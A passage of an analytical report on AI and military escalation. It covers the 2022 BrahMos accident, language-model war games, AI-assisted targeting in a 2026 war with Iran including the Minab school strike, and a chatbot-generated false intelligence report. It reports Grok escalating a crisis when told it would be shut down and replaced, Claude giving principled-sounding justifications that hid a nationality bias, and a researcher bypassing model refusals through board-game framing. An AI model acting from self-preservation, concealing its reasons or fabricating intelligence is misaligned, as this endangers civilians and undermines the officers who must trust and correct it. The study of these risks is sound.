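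A hotline call from India would probably have come too late to affect what Pakistan did during the flight. Someone at the launcher would have had to realise what had happened, report it and find an officer willing to admit it to a rival within about ten minutes. But Pakistan's forces stayed on alert for days, and a call within an hour could have shortened that period and given Pakistan's leaders a reason not to strike. Hotlines are therefore more useful for preventing retaliation than for stopping the initial error, and they would do little in a flash war that ended before anyone could call.

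Silence after an accident also encourages suspicion. A commentary for the Atlantic Council suggested that Indian air force personnel might have fired the missile on purpose, to lure Pakistan into mobilising or to test its air defences, and that this would explain why nobody used the hotline. The court papers are much more consistent with carelessness, but they became public long after the accident, so Pakistan had to decide how to respond without them.

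### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a common model for improving how states handle military accidents. According to Szarejko and Arquilla, it required ships to use accepted signals when manoeuvring near one another and to warn surface vessels when submarines were exercising nearby. It also required each side to report accidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and officials to meet every year to review how the agreement was working. It limited what ships did rather than how many each navy had, so neither side needed to count the other's weapons.

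Szarejko and Arquilla would like a similar agreement for cyber operations. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed one for autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. It could, for example, give uncrewed ships a recognised signal, common rules for keeping their distance, and a channel for navies to quickly disown a machine's behaviour. Unlike a ban, such an agreement would let armed forces keep their weapons. It would also help with the problem, raised by Altmann and Sauer, that nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone is acting on human orders.

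The hardest part would be getting one side to believe the other. Szarejko and Arquilla point out that in 1972 it was generally clear which ships were involved and who was at fault, while a country that suffers a cyberattack may not believe it was an accident. Autonomous weapons fall between these cases, because a navy can usually see whose drone hit its ship but not whether someone ordered the strike. A government could also blame software for a deliberate attack. After the BrahMos launch, Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and India refused. An agreement could require governments to share some evidence, though they would resist giving a rival the records of a missile they might have to use against it.

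By late 2026, neither the cyber version nor the one for autonomous systems appears to have become a treaty. India and Pakistan have also made little visible progress on missile agreements. The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure* (2022) noted that the two countries had no agreement to notify each other before testing cruise missiles, and in 2024 the Stimson Center was still treating a new missile agreement as something for the future. Advance notice of tests would not have helped in March 2022, because the launch was an accident. A duty to report an unplanned launch within the hour would have been more useful, and it would also apply to a launch caused by software.

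### The four questions

The crew had time to correct the error before the launch, since they only had to detach the connectors or heed the warnings. More time would not have helped after the launch, because BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism.

The fault was foreseeable. A March 2021 air force procedure already required the crew to disconnect the missiles, and by Sharma's account the launcher displayed warnings about this danger. After the accident, the defence minister told parliament that the government was reviewing its procedures, according to PRS Legislative Research (2022).

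Several people could have stopped the launch, if the Indian air force is right about what the crew knew. Pakistan could have tried to intercept the missile but chose not to.

The accident did not escalate beyond an alert and a diplomatic dispute. This is evidence against the premise that an adversary will answer an error with force, and it is stronger evidence than the false alarms of the Cold War because a missile actually landed in Pakistan. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis, when Pakistan might have expected more missiles to follow and would have had less reason to wait for an explanation.

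## War games with autonomous forces and language models

No real crisis has yet pitted two AI-run forces against each other. When an Indian missile crossed into Pakistan in 2022, for example, people in both countries decided what to do next. Researchers therefore study conflict between AI-run forces with war games, in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis. Strategists already relied on games to think about nuclear war because, as Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, there are no nuclear wars between states to observe.

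A game can reveal a route to escalation that planners had overlooked, and the players can explain afterwards why they took it. But it is a poor guide to how likely that route is, partly because players know that nobody will die. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give people a strong bias toward action. Most games are also run only a few times. If one of three runs ends in war, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of war in that game is about 1 to 91 per cent.

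### Human players and uncrewed forces

The research organisation RAND used a war game to explore how autonomous weapons might affect a conventional crisis. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) report that players signalled resolve by changing how autonomously their systems operated, and that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. The two findings may be connected, because a government that lets its ships act autonomously to show resolve also loses some of the time it would need to reconsider.

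RAND's game directly addressed the argument about machine speed but used no real autonomous ships. The designers and umpires of such a game decide how fast a machine reacts and what it fires at, so the escalation partly reflects their assumptions. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios. They also thought that past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets might offer insights, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are an obvious example.

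For *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran games in which national security professionals faced crises that were identical except for whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone responded less forcefully. A separate survey experiment supported the result, which Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint".

A real crisis had already followed this pattern. On 20 June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. According to The World (2022), the incident did not lead to a wider war because nobody was aboard. President Trump said at the time that he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

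Drones may still make conflict more common. In *The Remote Revolution*, a report on one of Lin-Greenberg's talks, Vercesi (2026) writes that Lin-Greenberg sets this "moral hazard effect" against the "escalation control effect". Suppose that replacing crewed aircraft with drones cuts the chance of a shootdown escalating from 10 to 4 per cent, but that governments send so many more drones that shootdowns rise from 10 to 30 a year. The expected number of escalations would rise from 1 to 1.2 a year.

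Lin-Greenberg's drones had human pilots on the ground, so the games tested how people react to losing a machine, regardless of what controls it. The results cast some doubt on the argument's last premise, that an adversary will respond to an error before anyone can explain it. If a malfunctioning drone destroys another drone, leaders have a good reason to wait. But the restraint came from people who cared whether anyone had died, and a program that returns fire automatically would fire even if no one had, unless someone had programmed it not to.

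### Early games between language models

Researchers can run a war game hundreds of times in a few hours with language models, but would need months or years with human players. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran such games in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, with five models playing the governments of invented nations. All five escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

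That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts play through an invented crisis between the United States and China, and had models simulate the same players. The models' responses broadly agreed with the experts' but differed in individual actions and could be more aggressive. The difference also depended on details of the scenario. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but *Human vs. Machine* remains important because most later studies compare models only with one another, so they can show that models often escalate but not that they escalate more than people would in the same game.

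### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed recent games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

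On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Each model filled 14 seats, counting both sides of the game against its copy, so 7 per cent in the table is a single case:

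| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose a concession in any game. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other responded with a less escalatory move only 25 per cent of the time.

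GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with explicit deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six seats in games without a deadline and in all eight of its seats in games with one. It also went from losing every game against the other models to winning six out of eight. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may account for part of the change.

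These deadlines also differed from those a radar crew faces, because they limited only the number of turns, and a model could take as long over its last decision as over its first. The result is therefore evidence about what a model does when waiting means certain defeat, as it might for a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike, but not about what it does when it has too little time to think.

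Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming an action up to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for most of a long crisis, and Gemini predicted that this would continue. Close to the deadline, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, while Gemini's only one was deliberate.

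This is accidental escalation in the strict sense, and it shows that errors are more dangerous near the top of the escalation ladder. A mistake of three steps during a diplomatic protest would have been survivable. But the accident rate was a design choice. At 10 per cent per action, a government that took ten nuclear-level actions would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Every accident in the game was escalatory, whereas real equipment also fails in harmless ways, such as a missile that does not launch.

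The scoring encouraged escalation more directly. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and the wider the gap between the two sides' actions, the more it gained. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but no voters, allies or bereaved families punished a leader for using nuclear weapons. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate further than its opponent and very little reason to concede.

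Models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules only partly explain the results. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash reached a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns.

### Models as advisers

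The language models in Payne's war games made decisions as heads of state, a role no government proposes to give them. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is more likely to affect such a decision by advising the people who make it.

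Jensen's team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested language models as advisers. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and whether the text mentioned a threat to that country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

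These advisers were far more cautious than Payne's leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, and each of the other models did so in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. The models recommended threatening nuclear use more often, and threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, another Chinese model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent, and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

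The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some inconsistency was to be expected, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers vary. A staff officer could get the same variation from an ordinary chatbot and might not notice it after asking only once. Asking five times would expose the disagreement but would not guarantee good advice, since Gemini was both the most consistent model and the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

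How often models recommended nuclear threats or use depended more on the country they were advising than on the added sentences about danger. On average, they did so in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and advice that suits one may not suit another. The added sentences raised the rate significantly for three models, by 8 percentage points at most.

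*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found much larger effects from a change of wording. Nine models advised Alpha, an invented country with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a contest with Beta, which had none. The models were told that Alpha's leaders expected to win and that Beta could not retaliate. When Alpha was already far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a strike in most runs whatever the language.

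Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The high launch rates were therefore recorded after the experimenter had bypassed one of the models' safeguards. They are still useful because an officer writing a prompt for an exercise might bypass the same safeguard unintentionally.

The newest models have had only informal tests. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, November 2026) tested versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. Each model played an AI managing a crisis and had to respond to a minor naval incident with no casualties. All five chose a diplomatic protest over sanctions and mobilisation every time. Fitoussi then added a sentence saying that if the AI chose de-escalation again, it would be shut down that night and replaced by equally competent human diplomats.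 Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, and kept doing so when Fitoussi raised the stated risk of war from 10 to 60 per cent. The other models almost always still chose the protest.

In another of Fitoussi's tests, models had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, when the strike would also kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Its explanations never mentioned nationality, and cited proportionality or the laws of war to justify opposite decisions on the same facts. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. These are one person's experiments with a few wordings, so they are better evidence that such behaviour can occur than of how common it is.

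### Why the results differ so much

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results are hard to reconcile with any fixed tendency to escalate:

| Test | GPT-5.2's role | What the set-up rewarded | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country | Nothing | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no explicit deadline | Head of state | Gaining territory | 1 of 6 seats |
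| Payne, explicit deadline | Head of state | Gaining territory before the last turn | 8 of 8 seats |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser in a board game | Winning, with no risk of retaliation | All 90 runs |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons and a single question gives it only one. Touchent also had GPT-5.2 do relatively little reasoning before it answered. Even so, a range from under 2 to 100 per cent suggests that the set-up strongly affects the results.

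League and Dawson reached a similar view from their own game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Without set goals, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but found ways out of the crisis. They found ways out again after League and Dawson gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson do not know which difference explains their milder results.

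Panda and Reddie put more weight on the models' training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. This could explain why Payne's models never conceded anything, but it fits less well with the restraint that the same kinds of model showed in other tests. Training must still matter in some way, because models differ under identical conditions. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's contest, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did.

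League and Dawson propose settling the question with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing only whether the model has a set goal and whether it picks its actions from a list. Until someone does this, anyone who claims that AI "chooses nuclear war in 95 per cent of games" should also describe the game.

Even with better scenarios, a fixed list of answers can distort results by leaving out sensible options. When Jensen's team added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine options or attach conditions to them. Letting players choose freely creates a different problem, because someone has to decide what each move leads to. In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) warns of "escalation-through-adjudication" in games where a language model also decides the outcomes. The model could turn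 an ambiguous naval patrol into an attack that no player had ordered. Matlin considers such games useful for finding faults in AI advisers, but not for showing that an adviser is safe.

It is also unknown how a model would behave in a real crisis. Human players have at least some idea of what a war would do to them. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, though the leaders they advised would still feel it.

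### Escalation and the capacity to command

These studies are often cited as evidence both that AI models choose to escalate and that military organisations cannot keep up with machines. Games between language models can test only whether the models escalate. In Payne's games, nobody supervised the models, and each turn began only after both had finished the previous one, so the speed of their decisions could not affect the results.

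How readily a model recommends escalation and how well an army can supervise it can also vary independently. Officers can easily overrule a model that gives aggressive advice in one report a day, but even a perfectly cautious program could overwhelm a headquarters by recommending targets faster than officers can check them. RAND's game bears on the problem of speed, and Lin-Greenberg's games bear on the adversary's response.

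Escalatory advice adds to the supervisors' work, but how much depends on how obvious it is. Any officer would notice a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, but it would be much harder to notice that a model consistently ranked the riskier of two air raids slightly higher. Fitoussi's test of the missile battery is worrying because each explanation looked reasonable by itself, and the influence of nationality appeared only when Fitoussi ran the same case with the names changed. An army could run that check before a war, but a duty officer could not run it with only five minutes to judge a single recommendation.

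A proper test of organisational capacity would need human staff working in real time. Two teams of officers could each supervise AI systems during a simulated crisis, with some errors planted in advance and a working stop command. Researchers would then raise the number of recommendations per hour and record how many errors the officers caught, how long a halt took, and whether the other team retaliated first. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, also emphasises how AI affects the judgement of the people it advises. Experiments on how far people trust AI advice cover part of this, but usually without an opponent who can retaliate.

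### The four questions

The games provide almost no evidence about whether people would have time to correct an error. Only RAND's game made machine speed part of the crisis, and its result depends on how fast the designers assumed the machines would be.

Language models' tendency to escalate is foreseeable. Researchers have warned about it since 2024, and an army can test a model before using it. Individual answers are much harder to predict, so a commander can learn from testing how often to expect bad advice, but not when it will come.

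Payne's game included no one who could stop the models. An army that uses models only as advisers still has a chance to intervene. Grok's response to the threat of replacement suggests that an army should also test whether a model's advice changes when the model is told that someone may switch it off.

Escalation was more common in Payne's games than in any of the real incidents, but machines made the decisions on both sides and the rules favoured the bolder side. In Lin-Greenberg's games, people decided how to respond to the loss of a drone, and they tended to hold back.

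## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders used a language model to help choose targets. On the first day, a missile that was almost certainly American hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Americans who attacked Minab were not defending themselves, unlike the crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries, who believed they were about to be hit. Some of the information that misled the attackers had been out of date for years.

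### From data to an approved strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone video. The data company Palantir built the present Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Air Force Times, the system combines several kinds of intelligence in one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and draws up strike plans. Anthropic's language model Claude, which runs inside Maven, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Senior officials quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets.

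Commanders still made the decisions:

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals | Analysts update the target database, largely by hand |
| Proposing targets | Classifies objects and ranks targets | Commanders decide which targets to put first |
| Planning the strike | Suggests a weapon and drafts a plan and a legal justification | Staff can check the intelligence behind the target, but doctrine makes this optional |
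| Approval | No reported role | A commander judges whether the target is military and orders the strike |

This arrangement keeps a person in the loop, but the AI ranks targets and argues that a strike is lawful, and both tasks come close to judgement. Jon Lindsay expected a neater division of work, arguing that AI would make predictions and leave judgement to people. An officer who is given the ranking and the legal argument may not think them through as carefully as one who has to write them from scratch.

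### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. Accounts differ on how many of these came from the software. Air Force Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of sets of coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets.

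A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. Ten reviewers working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target, roughly as long as a proper check took in the invented headquarters described earlier. With five reviewers, the time would fall to about seven minutes.

This calculation applies less to the many opening targets that air forces prepare long before a war, such as runways and naval bases, which don't move. At 15 minutes per target, ten people could check 1,000 of these in 25 hours of work each, or about three ordinary shifts, at any time in the months before the first strike. The pace of the first day is therefore a poor excuse for an error in a prepared target. The 14-minute figure is more relevant to targets that commanders choose during the fighting, which probably made up a growing share as the war went on. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report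 that the total number of targets passed 3,000 within days.

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets, but the supply of targeting specialists had been shrinking. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. In February 2026, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent. He also cut the civilian casualty assessment team at CENTCOM, which ran the campaign, from ten people to one. Such a team does much of its work after a strike, so this second cut may have delayed the discovery of mistakes more than it caused them.

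How much checking people need to do also depends on how often the software is wrong. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the software of 2026. They also measure object recognition, whereas in Minab it mattered who was using the building, which a program could have failed to establish even if it recognised the building perfectly.

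### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building was once inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a December 2025 satellite image that shows people in front of the school and what seems to be new paint on its walls and grounds. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

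The missiles, which investigators identified as Tomahawks, struck during morning classes. Iranian state media counted 168 dead, and a United Nations expert on education put the number at 175 or more. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13, and 26 were school staff. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths from the Minab strike and a second strike that day on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd. It attributed 22 to Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for the school. CENTCOM denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

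The Los Angeles Times published the most detailed public account of the error, summarised here from The Decoder. The American target database listed the school as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged this in a digital tool that was not linked to the database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old.

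The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Ding's theory of software development fits this history well, but it does not explain everything, because no software stopped the reviewers from correcting the entry, and someone could have telephoned the database's managers with the analyst's warning.

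Staff could also have caught the error through target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

### What investigators have found

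In conclusions published on 17 September 2026, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had attacked the school and that this was a war crime, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). It also concluded that the missiles that hit the school were aimed at that building, not at the naval base. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

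The mission gave a somewhat different account of the faulty intelligence. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), it reported that the United States believed a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify this sufficiently. The mission considered this worse than negligence because it believed the Americans knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked anyway.

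Both accounts could be true, since a report that a commander was in the building would have seemed more believable if the database listed the building as a naval facility. They have different implications for the argument about speed, though, because planners had years to correct an old database entry but may have had only hours to check a report about where a commander was that morning. The mission's evidence on this point is also indirect, coming from interviews with 73 people and from satellite images, photographs and videos. The American government did not answer the mission's requests for information.

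The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March (Michigan Public, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*) but had released no findings by the time the UN mission reported. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The closest to an official admission came in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) also quotes President Trump as saying in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

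### The dispute over AI's part

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that the question was still open in October.

Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran because they had given Maven outdated data (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought the missiles had simply flown to coordinates that someone had supplied. A Lawfare commentary argues that the problem was the Pentagon's practices, not the presence of AI.

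The evidence supports them on where the error began. An analyst's note failed to reach an old database, which could have happened without language models. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because American databases still listed the embassy at its previous address.

AI could still have made the error harder to catch. Maven may have ranked the building highly, or drafted a legal justification that repeated the database's description of it. No public evidence shows that it did either. Maven's records might resolve the question if they show when the building was added to the list, how long anyone spent looking at it and what the software recommended.

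The number of strikes matters even if the software did not contribute to this strike. Suppose one database entry in 200 is wrong. An air force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit the wrong building about once every four days, and it can stop after the first error to check the rest of the list. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about five wrong buildings on the first day, perhaps before anyone understands what went wrong with the first. AI that speeds up planning can therefore increase the harm from existing database errors even if it introduces no new ones.

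The evidence of hurried approval is stronger for Gaza. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that officers had often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected Hamas fighters. Its sources said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said that an officer might spend only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the magazine's sources are right, people chose to make review in Gaza much faster than the 14 minutes calculated for Iran.

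### Changes to Maven

Palantir has upgraded Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to Keating. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that CENTCOM also tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence.

Some targeting experts would like software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and alert a person to anything odd. This might well have worked in Minab, since the school was easy to find online. The comparison must use information from outside the target database, because a program that rereads a wrong entry will only confirm it. Independent sensors exposed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 in the same way. Automation bias could still lead reviewers to assume that a target without an alert is safe to strike.

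### Rules and institutions

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, which was in force when the war began, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates that a commander has approved does not meet this definition, even if software proposed the coordinates. The senior review therefore does not cover the stage of the process that failed in Minab.

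*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues that this kind of gap is to be expected because armed forces built their oversight around the speed of human thought, at a time when inventions mostly changed the information people received or the weapons that carried out their orders. Summers wants governments to decide which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate the new systems. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. This appears to have been the hearing on military AI and human rights held by the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission.

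Most of the Pentagon's recent decisions have favoured faster adoption. In January 2026 it launched what it called an AI acceleration strategy. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, a status that usually brings stable funding, and pushed for every service to adopt it by September. Around the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI. The new command could improve safety by giving one organisation responsibility for training and standards, or it could mainly help the services buy more systems.

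Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut some of the staff who might find faults. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees realistic weapons testing to shrink by about half. The cuts to civilian protection undid much of a plan the Pentagon adopted in 2022, after an American missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). ProPublica reports that while assessing how well the plan had been carried out, the inspector general found that the Pentagon's leaders had "withheld access" to the tools for tracking progress.

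Hegseth made the cuts after polling top commanders, who unanimously objected, according to ProPublica's reporting in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). Their objection carries weight because civilian protection rules constrain commanders most. By the end of August, the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians, in *Questions for Congress* (2026).

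### Escalation during a war

The war had already begun when the strike on Minab took place, but hitting a wrong target can still make a war wider, more intense or harder to end. Summers notes that even a lawful strike can divide a coalition or anger a third country whose support a peace settlement will need. An unlawful or mistaken strike is likely to do either more easily.

An enemy also has to guess why a strike happened. Iranian leaders could see that the missiles had hit the school itself, but not the old database entry or the analyst's note. Trump had repeatedly threatened Iran's civilian infrastructure during the war, according to Lotz, which made it easier to interpret the attack as policy. A government that believes its enemy is killing children on purpose has a stronger motive to attack civilians in return and less reason to trust a ceasefire. India took two days to admit that it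 had fired a missile into Pakistan by accident, whereas the United States had still not formally accepted responsibility more than six months after the Minab strike.

The same weakness could also draw another country into the war. In Belgrade in 1999, the out-of-date address led to the deaths of three Chinese journalists and a crisis with Beijing. During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report that an analyst prepared with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

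### The four questions

The Minab case gives little support to the claim that machines act too fast for people to correct them, because the military had years to correct the database entry and could have checked a prepared list of targets before the war. That would change if planners chose the school because of a report that arrived on the morning of the strike. The case better supports the premise that supervision does not keep up with the work, since the number of targets rose while the Pentagon was cutting some of the staff who guard against mistakes.

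The fault was foreseeable. An analyst had noticed the change at the site in 2019, and GAO had warned about the database a year later.

Several people had the authority to stop the strike, including anyone who reviewed the building and the commander who approved it, but the analyst's note never reached the commanders. As with the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, someone in the same armed forces already had the information that could have prevented the attack.

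No one can say with confidence whether the strike on the school escalated the war. It came on the first day, when Iran already had strong reasons to retaliate, so Iran's response to it is hard to separate from its response to the invasion of its airspace and the hundreds of other strikes.

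## The AI-written report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship, 2026

An old database entry misled the Americans who approved a strike in Minab. Elsewhere in the same war, in the spring of 2026, an American analyst used a chatbot that produced a new error, which led armed forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, made the episode public.

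### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst queried a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

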